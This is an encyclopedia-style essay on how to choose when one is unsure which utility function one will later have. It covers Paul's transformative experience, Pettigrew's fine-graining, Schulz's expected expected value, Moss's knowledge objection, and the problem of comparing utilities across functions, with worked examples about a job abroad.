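# Choosing when you do not know which utility function you will have

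## What it means to be uncertain about one's own future values

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Its central rule is to maximize expected utility, which means weighting the value of each possible result of an act by its probability and picking the act with the highest total. The rule needs both a set of probabilities and a measure of what the agent wants. In the standard theory, agents are often unsure about the world, such as whether it will rain, but hardly ever about what they want. *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems* observes that the orthodox theory covers only uncertainty about the actual state of nature.

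Suppose an agent is offered a job abroad. She can take it (Go) or remain where she is (Stay). Some years from now she will have one of two sets of preferences, u1 or u2, and she does not know which.

| | by u1 | by u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | 0 |
| Stay | 4 | 6 |

She will think life abroad is much the better option if she ends up with u1, and the opposite if she ends up with u2. The numbers are arbitrary, but people do face choices of this kind. A post on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, lists leaving one's home country, starting a family and joining a revolution among the decisions that the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and L. A. Paul call "big" or "transformative".

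### Acts, states, outcomes and expected utility

An act is something the agent can do, here Go or Stay. A state is a way the world may be for all the agent knows, such as the new employer prospering or failing. States exclude one another and together cover every possibility. An outcome is what results from an act in a state, such as living abroad and working for a firm that prospers. Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its best-known form in 1954, treated an act as a function from states to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that this scheme neatly separates belief from desire, since the agent has beliefs about states and desires for outcomes. One's own future preferences fit the scheme badly because the agent is uncertain about them, as she is about states, but they also rank the outcomes.

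A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s‖a) × u(a & s), summing over all states s.

The notation P(s‖a) comes from *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2017), a book on how to decide when one's values change over time. It stands for the agent's probability for state s on the supposition that she performs act a. Savage's formula uses P(s) instead, which suits states that the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. The supposition matters in Pettigrew's example of a driving test, where practising may well raise the chance of a pass.

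For example, suppose the agent is sure to have u1, but the new employer may fail, in which case going would be worth only 2. If she puts the chance of failure at one in four, the expected utility of Go is ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2 = 8. Staying is worth 4, so she should go.

### Where the numbers come from

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to calculate expected utility, because the size of the gaps between outcomes also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two even-chance gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first looks better because its average is 3 and the second's is 2.5. But if the numbers record only the order of the outcomes, the 5 could just as well be a 10, and the second gamble would then look better, with an average of 5.

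Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derived the spacing between utilities from preferences between gambles. We can add a third outcome, being out of work at home, which is the worst of the three under u1, and assign it 0 and Go 10. We then offer someone with u1 a gamble that yields Go with probability p and unemployment otherwise, and vary p until she is indifferent between the gamble and Stay. If that happens at p = 0.4, Stay is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, the figure in the table. If it happened only at p = 0.9, Stay would be worth 9, nearly as much as Go.

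The 0 and the 10 were arbitrary choices. Starting from 1 and 6 would have made Stay worth 3 and described the same preferences. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does any u′ = αu + β with α positive. Pettigrew compares this with temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit measure with different zeros and units. It therefore makes no sense to say that by u1 going is two and a half times as good as staying, but we can say that the step from Stay up to Go is one and a half times the step from unemployment up to Stay, because that ratio is the same on every permissible scale.

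Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method works for any agent whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions, and only for such an agent:

- Completeness: she can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
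- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with some third prospect.

People often violate the Independence axiom in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised, and many philosophers doubt that this is irrational. Still, Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, describes arguing from such axioms as the orthodox defence of expected utility. Few people accept the older defence, that maximizing expectations gives the best results over an endless run of independent gambles, because nobody faces an endless run.

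Tarsney also stresses that the theorem does not tell an agent to maximize the average of some independently measured quantity of good. An agent who cares only about saving lives, and cares about each life equally, can satisfy every axiom and still be as cautious as she likes in gambling with lives. The 10 and the 4 under u1 summarize which gambles a person with those preferences would take, not amounts of happiness. For the same reason, the gap of six under u1 and the gap of six under u2 are not meaningfully equal, since multiplying every number under u2 by a hundred would still describe the same preferences. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* raises this problem for a single agent unsure which of two utility functions is hers.

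A more specific worry is that the method assigns values to sure outcomes. *The value of risk in transformative experience* argues that the risks in a life-changing choice, such as turning into someone one now finds objectionable, are part of what gives the choice its value, so the method measures that value wrongly. If that is right, the 10 for Go already leaves out what those risks contribute.

### Not knowing what one wants, what one will want, or what is right

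People can be ignorant of their present preferences. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, considers someone who has never tasted Vegemite and can take a bet that wins him a piece of Vegemite toast if a coin lands heads and loses him £1 if it lands tails. He knows how bad it is to lose £1. He also already assigns some utility to the toast, but he does not know what it is, because it depends largely on a taste he has never experienced.

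Pettigrew's prospective adoptive parent, in the same article, has a different problem, which comes from her later preferences. She knows that she now values time with friends above time with family, and that her priorities will reverse if she adopts a child. The agent with the job offer doesn't know which way her preferences will go, so she faces uncertainty about u1 and u2 as well as the possibility that her preferences will change.

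Uncertainty about morality is different from uncertainty about one's own values. *Rationality and Moral Risk* deals with an agent who doubts the basic principles of morality, not merely the consequences of her acts. She could know exactly what she wants now and what she will want at seventy, and still have that doubt. The OUPblog post illustrates the difference with its left-wing author, who is considering an unchangeable will that leaves everything to a health charity. He thinks it quite likely that he will drift to the right with age, and he abhors the views he may come to hold. Even if he could forecast what he will want done with the money, he would still think his future self mistaken. As Pettigrew remarks, acting on a morality one does not share means using a utility function that is not one's own. An agent who is unsure of her own values, however, is still trying to act on them.

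The table for Go and Stay concerns future preferences, but it would look the same if u1 and u2 were two moral theories. This is one reason writers on the two subjects borrow each other's tools.

### Values that an experience reveals and values that it changes

Even if we consider only her future values, "she will have u1 or u2" can describe two different situations. Paul's work on transformative experience has terms for both. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) calls an experience epistemically transformative when it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have learned this without the experience. Her model is Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has lived all her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that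 Mary could not have known beforehand whether red would delight or frighten her, and so could not have known what seeing it would be worth to her.

A personally transformative experience radically changes what it is like to be the person who has it, perhaps by replacing her core preferences, but it need not teach her anything. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) explains that such an experience matters for decision theory because it alters her utility function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, tasting Vegemite is probably only an epistemic transformation, which teaches a person something without changing her in this way. Paul holds that a first child brings both kinds of change for most people, and she concludes that nobody can rationally choose parenthood or childlessness by imagining what it would be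 like.

The same encyclopedia entry describes a dispute about how many experiences are impossible to know about without having them. Elizabeth Harman argues that looking after a much younger sibling gives at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that a person with enough such experience may already have undergone the epistemic transformation, so having her own child would not be epistemically transformative for her. That seems a fair reply, but it means that whether an experience is epistemically transformative depends on the person, and that some people can know much more than others about what it will be like.

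Consider the job abroad again. The agent's character may already settle how she would take to living there, even though she does not know it yet. In that case, moving would reveal her values, though a long visit might do so with less disruption, and whatever she learned would be evidence about what she wants today. Alternatively, she may know that she now prefers her life at home but be unable to predict whether years abroad would make her prefer life there. That later preference would be new, so learning about it would give her no evidence about her present one, and it is much less obvious why she should defer to it.

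In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli similarly distinguish preferences that change because the agent learned something about the world from preferences that change fundamentally. Like most writers on this subject, they think fundamental change sometimes happens, and they reject the traditional suspicion that only our information changes. Still, a person who has come to love a foreign city after five years there may be unable to say whether she discovered a taste she already had or acquired a new one.

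### Whether the choice affects which values one gets

The agent may acquire u1 because she goes abroad, or she may acquire it whatever she does. Pettigrew's book opens with cases of both sorts. Erik's pension scheme offers him a £6,000 trip to a theme park at the age of ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. He will probably have lost his taste for theme parks by then, whether or not he pays. A grave diagnosis or a shift in the surrounding culture can also change what a person values without any choice on her part. Aneri, on the other hand, is choosing between training for the police and working as a conservation officer, and she knows that police training would lead her to value conformity more than she does now. Her choice therefore affects which values she will have when she looks back on it.

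When the choice has this influence, the direction of the influence matters a great deal. Suppose going is certain to give the agent u1 and staying is certain to give her u2. Then she will be content either way, because if she goes she will rate going at 10 and staying at 4, and if she stays she will rate staying at 6 and going at 0. Now suppose instead that going gives her u2 and staying gives her u1. If she goes, she will rate her life at 0 and wish for the 6 she gave up. If she stays, she will rate it at 4 and wish for the 10. Pettigrew's Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel, will likewise regret either choice. Writing it would raise her literary standards above what the novel achieves, while not writing it would leave her with standards the novel would have met.

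All these variants share one table of utilities. They differ in P(s‖a), the probability that the agent will have u1 or u2, supposing she performs a given act. If her values will develop the same way whatever she does, that probability is the same for Go and Stay.

### Statewise Dominance and Unanimity

Some comparisons seem like they should be easy even for an agent who cannot assign probabilities to anything. Two principles are meant to cover these comparisons.

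Under **Statewise Dominance** (Dominance for short), an agent should prefer act A to act B if A has a better outcome than B in every state.

Suppose one contract pays £50,000 if the employer prospers and £40,000 if it fails, while a second, otherwise identical contract pays £45,000 and £35,000. An agent who prefers more money to less should prefer the first contract, however likely failure is.

A stronger version requires only that A's outcome be at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Both versions apply only when the acts don't influence which state comes about. A learner driver who hates practising would be happier not practising whether she passes or fails, but that is a poor reason not to practise if practice makes her more likely to pass. The restriction matters for agents like Aneri because, if states include facts about an agent's future values, a choice that affects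 those values also affects which state the agent will be in.

**Unanimity**: if every utility function that the agent might have ranks act A above act B, the agent should prefer A to B.

For example, the agent's current employer might offer a pay rise that increases the value of staying from 4 to 5 under u1 and from 6 to 7 under u2. Both functions rank staying with the rise above staying without it, so she should prefer staying with the rise, whichever function she will have.

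Between Go and plain Stay, Unanimity is silent, because u1 and u2 disagree.

The principles are similar, but Dominance compares outcomes state by state, which requires a ranking of outcomes, while Unanimity compares whole acts, one utility function at a time. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, show that they can conflict when the utility functions belong to different people. Suppose a father can pay either for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for eight years of study, up to a doctorate, for whichever child does better in the next school test. Each child cares only about their own years at university and believes they have a one-in-three chance of winning. Each therefore expects 8/3 years from the contest, which is less than 3, so both prefer the two shorter degrees. But whoever wins, the contest produces eight years of study in total,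 compared with six for the two degrees. If the father ranks outcomes by total years, he should hold the contest according to Dominance but not according to Unanimity.

The conflict depends on the children's pessimism, since the chances they give themselves of winning add up to only two thirds. If they shared one set of probabilities, their expected years from the contest would sum to eight, and at least one of them would prefer it. A single agent who is unsure of her future values has only one set of probabilities, so any conflict between the two principles in her case must have a different cause.

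## Treating one's future utility function as an unknown fact

An agent can use the same set of probabilities for doubts about her own values as for doubts about an employer's finances. This is the main proposal for choosing under uncertain values. Pettigrew worked it out in his article on transformative experience, as a reply to Paul, and in his later book he calls it fine-graining. The agent starts from the usual list of acts and states and then does four things:

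1. She lists the utility functions she might have, u1, u2 and so on.
2. She splits each state by which of these functions is hers. "The employer prospers" becomes "the employer prospers and my utility function is u1" and "the employer prospers and my utility function is u2".
3. She gives each refined state a probability, on the supposition that she performs the act in question.
4. She multiplies that probability by the utility which the refined state's own function assigns to the outcome, and adds up the results.

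As a formula:

EU(a) = Σ P(s & uᵢ‖a) × uᵢ(a & s), summing over all states s and all functions uᵢ.

Inside the probability, "uᵢ" is short for "my utility function is uᵢ".

If we ignore doubt about the employer for now, the earlier example of the job abroad has only two refined states, one for u1 and one for u2. Suppose the agent gives u1 a probability of 0.6, whether she goes or stays.

- Go: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
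- Stay: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8

She should go. She could not say what going was worth to her until she split the states, because it is worth 10 in one refined state and 0 in the other. Now she is unsure only which of the two she is in.

In an example from Pettigrew's book, a man is deciding whether to apply to adopt a child and has three possible future utility functions. For simplicity, his application is sure to succeed. He thinks he might value being a parent at −12, 3 or 10, on the same scale as the rest of his utilities, and he bases his probabilities for these values, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, on other parents' reports. Parenthood then has an expected utility of −3.6 + 1.8 + 1 = −0.8, so he should apply only if he values remaining child-free at less than that. If he had considered only the most likely value, 3, he would have applied whenever he valued remaining child-free at less than 3.

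He can do all this without any idea of what being a parent is like. He needs only the possible values, as Pettigrew points out, and those are just numbers. He can gather evidence about which number is right, as he would for any other empirical question.

Pettigrew devised the method for someone who doesn't know their current utility function. Applying it to a utility function that the agent will acquire only later also requires assuming that their later values should count in their choice now.

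### Schulz on uncertain preferences

Fine-graining is useful only if a rational person can be unsure what she prefers. In *Uncertain preferences in rational decision*, Schulz (2020) argues that she can be, and that uncertainty about preferences should play the same role in a decision as uncertainty about the world.

Schulz's argument concerns preferences that change gradually. It is inspired by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who denies that we are always in a position to know our own mental states. Someone who moves abroad might at first prefer her old home, then come to prefer the new country by steps too small to notice. She can tell what she prefers at the beginning and at the end, but it would be strange to demand that she be certain around the point where her preference switches. Schulz needs only that claim about certainty. Williamson's argument, applied to her case, leads to the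 stronger conclusion that at some point she does not know which country she prefers.

On its own, this argument may not show much. Keith DeRose has suggested, in reply to Williamson, that a concept can be unclear at its margins and still be clear in its core applications. Someone could therefore accept the argument and hold that people know all their strong preferences, which would confine the uncertainty to near-ties, where a mistake matters little. But Schulz has another argument that is not limited to near-ties. Some theorists link preferences to what a person would choose, and people can be unsure what they would choose even when a great deal depends on it. Uncertainty about future preferences is easier to establish, since no one can learn by introspection what she will want in ten years.

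Schulz's rule is to maximize the expectation of expected utility, or "expected expected value". The agent works out the expected utility of an act by each function she might have, and then averages the results, weighting each by the probability that the function is hers:

EEU(a) = Σ P(uᵢ) × [Σ P(s) × uᵢ(a & s)], with the outer sum over functions and the inner sum over states.

This can differ from acting on the preference one most probably has. Schulz discusses Katherine, who is deciding whether to have another child. If her preference for another child would be weak and her preference against one would be strong, the risk could outweigh the fact that she more probably wants the child. The same can happen with the job abroad. With the original numbers, going beats staying by six under u1 and loses by six under u2, so the more probable function decides the matter. If Stay were worth 12 under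 u2, staying would come to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.2, and it would beat going at 6, although u1 is still the likelier function. (This takes for granted that the two functions share a scale.)

Schulz also mentions a possible long-run argument for the rule, which resembles the older defence of expected utility that few people accept.

In this formula, the probability of a utility function does not depend on the state or the act, and the probability of a state does not depend on the act. Schulz acknowledges that his theory ignores any connection between preferences and either acts or worldly facts, much as Savage's ignores any connection between acts and worldly facts. The earlier example, in which the new employer might fail, can illustrate the problems this can cause. As before, failure has a probability of one in four and reduces the value of going under u1 from 10 to 2. Under u2, going is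 worth 0 whether or not the employer fails.

| Refined state | Go | Stay | Probability if values and employer are unrelated | Probability if they are linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer prospers, u1 | 10 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Employer fails, u1 | 2 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Employer prospers, u2 | 0 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Employer fails, u2 | 0 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

If her values are independent of whether the employer fails, the expected utility of going is 0.45 × 10 + 0.15 × 2 = 4.8, the same as staying. But a failed employer might well put her off life abroad. In the last column, the chance of failure is still one in four and the chance of u1 is still 0.6, but the expected utility of going rises to 0.55 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 5.6, while Schulz's formula still gives 4.8.

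A connection between acts and preferences, like the one in Aneri's choice of career, can even reverse the ranking of the options. If we leave the employer out again, and u1 has a probability of only 0.3 if she goes and 0.8 if she stays, then going is worth 3 and staying 4.4. The fine-graining formula can account for this because it already uses probabilities under the supposition of a particular act. Schulz says that one could amend his own theory similarly, by moving it closer to evidential or causal decision theory, the two main theories that allow for links between acts and states.

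### Paul's objection

Paul's objection is that for some choices the agent cannot fill in the numbers. Pettigrew calls it the Utility Ignorance Objection. Daniel Villiger (2024), who surveys the debate in *Transformative Experience*, an article in the journal *Philosophy Compass*, calls it the value ignorance objection. One can set it out like this:

1. To choose rationally, an agent must work out the expected utility of her options and choose on that basis.
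2. To work it out, she must know what utility she assigns to each possible outcome.
3. That utility depends in part on what it would be like for her to live through the outcome.
4. She can assess that part only by imagining the outcome, and she can imagine only the kinds of experience she has had.
5. Some options, such as having a first child, lead to a kind of experience she has never had.

So she does not know the utilities that the rule calls for, and she cannot choose rationally by means of it.

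Paul's objection starts from the premise that decision theory governs how people reach their choices, as well as evaluating the choices themselves. Pettigrew illustrates the difference with someone who takes an umbrella because he always dresses as much like Mary Poppins as he can. Rain is likely and he hates getting wet, so taking the umbrella maximizes his expected utility. He is fully rational if decision theory only evaluates choices, but not if it also governs how people reach them. The objection also depends on utilities being real mental states from which preferences derive. Many economists treat utilities merely as a way of summarizing preferences, so on their view there is no further fact, beyond the preferences, that the agent has failed to find out.

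Critics such as Yoaav Isaacs argue that standard decision theory has no problem here, because agents choose on their current preferences and never need to look up their utilities. This is correct, but it doesn't help someone who has not yet formed a preference and wants guidance in forming one. Pettigrew makes the related point that if preferences come first, people asked to justify them would have nothing to say, whereas in practice they do give reasons.

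Paul sometimes hints at a stronger claim, that the agent has no utility for the outcome before the experience. Villiger quotes a reply in which Paul writes that agents lack "psychologically real, rationally assignable utilities" for outcomes they cannot represent. Pettigrew doubts that Paul's examples establish this. If utility measured the intensity of a pleasure, for instance, there could be a fact about how much someone would enjoy an outcome even if he had no way to learn it. The stronger claim also matters less for questions about future values, because the hypothesis that the agent will have u1 is about her future utility function, even if nothing in her present mind corresponds to it.

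Other critics reject the emphasis on what an outcome is like. *Choosing to be changed*, which otherwise accepts Paul's problem as genuine, gives the example of Julia, a doctor from a small English town who is considering work in a Syrian hospital. She cannot imagine the work, but she knows that she values being a doctor and helping people in need. The paper argues that this gives her good reason to go, whatever the experience turns out to be like. Paul allows that people can choose on such grounds, as a queen might have a child because the throne needs an heir. She is concerned with people who ask what they themselves want from the experience. For them, she argues, the unknown part of the value could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything they do know.

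Paul proposes that such people keep using decision theory but base their choice on whether they want to discover what the experience is like, however good or bad it turns out to be. Someone who has never eaten durian, a fruit that many people love and many others hate, would compare the value of finding out how it tastes with the value of not finding out. This proposal has won few supporters. Pettigrew objects that the value of discovery is only one of many things that determine the utility of an outcome, so choosing on it alone is no better motivated than choosing on moral value alone or beauty alone. Villiger adds that the proposal does not help when both options would be new, as when someone chooses between two careers she has never tried.

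### Using other people's experience

An agent who cannot imagine parenthood can still ask parents about it. They may be unable to convey what it is like, but they can tell her how much they value it, which is all fine-graining requires. Pettigrew supposes that in a large random sample from a population he belongs to, 70 per cent assign a high utility to being a parent and 30 per cent a low one. Without other evidence, he could reasonably be 70 per cent confident that he would assign it a high utility.

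Paul accepts that the agent can split the states and assign them probabilities. According to Villiger, she also accepts that testimony can sometimes lead to a rational choice. But she considers such a choice inauthentic, because the agent has not made it from a first-personal point of view. Paul compares the agent to someone who obeys a morality whose values he does not share, or who follows a group he has little in common with, and warns of "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality".

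Pettigrew thinks the comparison fails, because a prospective parent consults the survey to learn about his own values, not to replace them. Suppose the parent learns that everyone in the sample has values drastically unlike his in every other part of life. He would drop the 70 per cent figure at once, because the sample would no longer be good evidence of his own values. If he had been deferring to the majority, this difference would not matter to him.

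This is a good answer to the charge that the agent is letting other people decide, but it may not answer everything Paul has in mind. Villiger reads Paul as saying that even an agent who miraculously knew the exact value of an outcome would not choose authentically unless she had imagined the outcome for herself. If so, better evidence alone could not make her choice authentic.

### Moss's demand for knowledge

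The philosopher Sarah Moss, whose argument Pettigrew sets out at length, also objects to choosing on the basis of statistics, but for a reason unrelated to authenticity. Moss holds that judgements of probability can amount to knowledge, as ordinary beliefs can. Suppose two people both think that a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. One knows the coin's objective chance. The other is relying on an expert who, this time, made the figure up. Both have the right figure and good reason to accept it, but only the first has knowledge.

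According to Moss, a general statistic often fails to give knowledge about a particular person. About 0.7 per cent of living people will die in the next year. But if you meet a 35-year-old man, you do not know that his chance of dying is 0.7 per cent, because you cannot rule out that the rate is quite different among men or 35-year-olds. Similarly, figures for all parents may not hold for adoptive parents, gay men or people with a particular family network. When the stakes are high, these possible differences become relevant, and an agent who cannot rule them out lacks knowledge.

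Moss then adds that a probability can be a reason for a choice only if the agent knows it, and that what the agent may do depends on the most specific judgement of probability she knows. Suppose the agent with the job offer knows only that the probability of u1 lies between 0.4 and 0.8. At 0.4 going is worth 4 and staying 5.2, while at 0.8 going is worth 8 and staying 4.4. Some theories permit any act that is best on at least one probability in the range, so they would allow her to go or stay. Stricter theories permit only an act that is best on every probability in the range, and neither act is.

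Pettigrew first observes that new experiences play no special part in Moss's argument. A doctor may know that a treatment cured 98 per cent of trial patients and severely harmed the other 2 per cent, and still be unable to rule out that the odds differ for patients like hers. So even if Moss is right, she has not vindicated Paul's claim that new experiences pose a problem of their own.

He also thinks Moss has misidentified the fault in copying a single statistic. Suppose he sees one of two identical twins, Craig and Charlie, whom he cannot tell apart. He does not know that it is Craig, and he is not even justified in believing it, because he is aware that it could be Charlie. Likewise, a person is unjustified in adopting the figure for parents in general if he knows that parents like him may differ. That sounds worse for fine-graining, since hardly anyone thinks unjustified probabilities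 are good enough for a fully rational choice.

The agent can remedy this fault by assigning probabilities to the different rates that might hold for people like her. Suppose that 60 per cent of all emigrants come to have u1. The agent is rather anxious, and she thinks the rate among anxious emigrants is equally likely to be 60 or 30 per cent. Her probability for u1 should then be 0.45. Going is now worth 4.5 and staying 5.1, so the correction reverses the original verdict.

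Moss could reply that the result is still not knowledge, since the agent may have overlooked a relevant trait. Pettigrew answers that by this standard hardly anyone would know that rain in the next ten minutes is at least 50 per cent likely, because hardly anyone knows all the causes involved. He also does not accept knowledge as an ideal to aim for. He thinks a merely justified belief that rain is at least 90 per cent likely would be just as good as knowing that it is at least 50 per cent likely, if not better.

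The practical difference between the two theories may be small. If the agent's evidence justifies any probability between 0.4 and 0.8, Pettigrew's version of the orthodox theory lets her adopt any of these and act on it. She may therefore choose any option that is best on some probability in the range, which is exactly what Moss's rule permits when combined with the more lenient theory.

### Which premise carries the dispute

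Pettigrew does not deny that the value of a new experience can be unknowable in advance, but he argues that the agent does not need to know it. After fine-graining, she needs only a probability for each value the experience might have. Paul grants that the agent can form such probabilities, so ignorance alone no longer supports Paul's conclusion. Her argument then depends on the premise that the agent must assess the outcome by imagining it, and on the claim that a choice made any other way is not properly the agent's own.

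Villiger reports that this premise has probably attracted the most criticism. Some critics think people can imagine parenthood at least roughly, because it resembles things they have already experienced, even if nobody can imagine becoming a vampire. Others cite a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This finding counts against treating new experiences as a special case, though it does not show that either kind of prediction is accurate.

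Paul makes an exception that is hard to square with a strict requirement to imagine the outcome. If science can tell an agent with very high accuracy that an outcome would be bad for her, as it arguably can with heroin, she may refuse it rationally and authentically without having tried it. Accurate evidence about her future then replaces imagination, which raises the questions of how accurate the evidence must be and why figures on parenthood or emigration could never be good enough. Villiger notes that nobody has satisfactorily defined what authentic choice requires, and he considers it an open question whether rational choice is possible in these cases. He adds that, authenticity aside, an agent may be unable to list every outcome that a new experience could bring, in which case she cannot complete even the first step of fine-graining.

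## Comparing utilities across different utility functions

An agent who can list her possible utility functions and give each a probability still may not be able to use the fine-graining formula. The formula adds numbers from u1 to numbers from u2, but the zero and the unit of each function are arbitrary. In the case of the job abroad, with a probability of 0.6 for u1, going was worth 6 and staying 4.8. We can triple every number under u2 without changing any preference that u2 represents:

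| | by u1 | by u2 | by u2, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | 4 | 6 | 18 |

Staying is now worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 18 = 9.6, while going is still worth 6, so the advice has reversed although nothing about the agent or her prospects has changed. Any multiplier above 1.5 would have reversed it.

Tripling u2 has the same effect on the choice as raising its probability from 0.4 to 2/3. The formula multiplies each utility by a probability, so tripling the numbers under u2 is the same as tripling its weight, from 0.4 to 1.2. The weight of u1 is still 0.6, so the ratio is two to one in favour of u2, as it would be with probabilities of 2/3 for u2 and 1/3 for u1. With those probabilities and the original utilities, going is worth about 3.3 and staying about 5.3. These are the earlier totals, 6 and 9.6, divided by 1.8, so the agent should again stay.

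### Why choices do not reveal the scale

Observing what people choose may not reveal the right scale. Economists and statisticians ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to infer people's probabilities from their bets. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning £100 if a certain event happens and winning £100 if it doesn't. We can infer that she gives the event a probability of one half only if we assume that £100 is worth the same to her in both cases. If the event is her falling ill, it may not be. Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of the same prize varies with the state of the world.

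*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) shows that the inference fails completely without this assumption. If the prize is worth only half as much to her when the event does not happen, her indifference fits a probability of 1/3 for the event, because 1/3 × 1 = 2/3 × ½. Baccelli relates this to an example by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, in which the event affects an exchange rate. Say a pound buys one dollar if the event happens and half a dollar if it doesn't, and someone is indifferent between winning a pound if it happens and winning a pound if it doesn't. The same preferences imply that she gives the event a probability of 1/2 if we treat the pound as having a constant value to her, and 1/3 if we treat the dollar as constant.

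To prove the general case, take any probabilities p(s) and utilities u that fit a person's choices, and any other probabilities q(s), where both give every state a positive probability. Multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s). When we weight the new utilities by q(s), the q(s) cancels, so every act has the same expected utility as before. In the running example, we could replace 0.6 and 0.4 with 1/3 and 2/3 if we also multiplied u1 by 1.8 and u2 by 0.6. Going would still have an expected utility of 6, and staying 4.8. An observer who saw only the agent's choices could not tell whether she thought u2 fairly unlikely, or thought it likely but gave its utilities less weight.

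Savage's theory yields unique probabilities only by ruling out state-dependent utility. The economist Edi Karni has stressed that this restriction is a convention that the axioms do not imply. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* describes it as the assumption that an act with the same consequence in every state also has the same utility in every state, and adds that no observed choices could refute it. The convention is incompatible with fine-graining, which splits states so that living abroad can be worth 10 in one and 0 in another.

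The result has some exceptions. The economist Jacques Drèze found that choices can reveal probabilities when a person can influence which state comes about, as Aneri can influence her future values by choosing a career. Baccelli proves a version of this and argues that influence is unnecessary if the person follows certain rules other than expected utility. But his proof assumes that a single utility function, the same in every state, fits the person's choices, whereas u1 and u2 differ. He holds that the problem remains unsolvable when a person maximizes expected utility and has no influence over the states.

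An agent choosing for herself is better placed than an economist observing her, since she can base her probabilities on surveys and testimony. If these support a probability of 0.4 for u2, her choice between Go and Stay would show whether she was in effect multiplying u2 by more or less than 1.5. But this doesn't help her, because she wants to use the calculation to make that choice.

There may still be a fact about the scale. *Realism and representations in decision theory* holds that two combinations of probabilities and utilities can fit the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. On that view, "fairly unlikely, but a matter of great importance to me" and "likely, but less important" describe different states of mind, even when they lead to the same choices. The agent then needs evidence about the scale other than her choices.

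### Comparing from a single standpoint

*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) recovers unique probabilities by assuming that a person also has preferences over lotteries whose prizes are combinations of a state and an outcome. For the agent with the job offer, such a prize might be "living abroad with u1" or "staying at home with u2". No one could offer her such a lottery, because no one can choose her utility function for her, but she may still prefer one such lottery to another.

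Her answers would distinguish the two scales. On the original numbers, going with u1 is worth 10, staying with u2 is worth 6, and going with u2 is worth 0. She should therefore be indifferent between staying with u2 for sure and a lottery with a 0.6 chance of going with u1 and a 0.4 chance of going with u2. With u2 tripled, staying with u2 is worth 18, making it the best of the three outcomes, so she should refuse the lottery at any odds. In an article on betting and belief, Baccelli argues that every complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility must draw on preferences that extend beyond choices, as these do.

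John Harsanyi used the same device to compare different people. Pettigrew illustrates it with Aneri and two friends, Ben and Camille. Aneri asks whether she would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another, and which gambles between such prospects she would accept. Her answers put Ben's and Camille's utilities on one scale. Harsanyi requires her to rank any two prospects of being Ben as Ben does, and similarly for Camille.

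To apply this to her own future, Aneri would have to see things as her future selves will. That may usually be easier than empathizing with another person, but Pettigrew doubts it is easy in the cases that matter most. He asks whether he could judge accurately which would be worse, losing his job now or being a parent whose child has lost theirs. Paul would say he could not.

Even if the agent empathizes perfectly, Harsanyi's requirement does not determine how much Ben's prospects count against Camille's. It requires the agent to rank Ben's prospects as Ben does, which is compatible with any multiplier on Ben's utilities. The left-wing author who expects to drift to the right might understand exactly how strongly he will want his money spent differently, and still not care whether his later self gets its way. If he bases the scale on his present preferences between lotteries, the numbers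 for his later self will be tiny, because they will reflect his present opinion of that self as well as the strength of its desires.

In *Uncertain preferences in rational decision*, Schulz suggests that the problem of comparing utilities may not arise for a single person. Someone who is unsure whether she prefers an option greatly or only slightly plausibly has one scale in mind and is unsure where the option lies on it. She evaluates all her options from one standpoint, so there are no separate scales to align.

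This works well for uncertainty about one's present preferences. The man who has never tasted Vegemite knows how bad it would be to lose £1. His hypotheses about the toast are about how it compares with losing that pound, which has the same value in all of them. The agent with the job offer has no such fixed point of comparison if moving would change what she wants generally. Her present standpoint may be neither u1 nor u2. She can say how much she now cares about being content at home with u2, but this may differ from the strength of the preferences she would then have.

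### Giving every function the same best and worst outcomes

Some methods avoid these judgements by standardizing each function. The zero-one rule rescales every function so that its best outcome has utility 1 and its worst has utility 0. This fixes the zero and the unit of each function without requiring the agent to know how it would feel to have u1 or u2.

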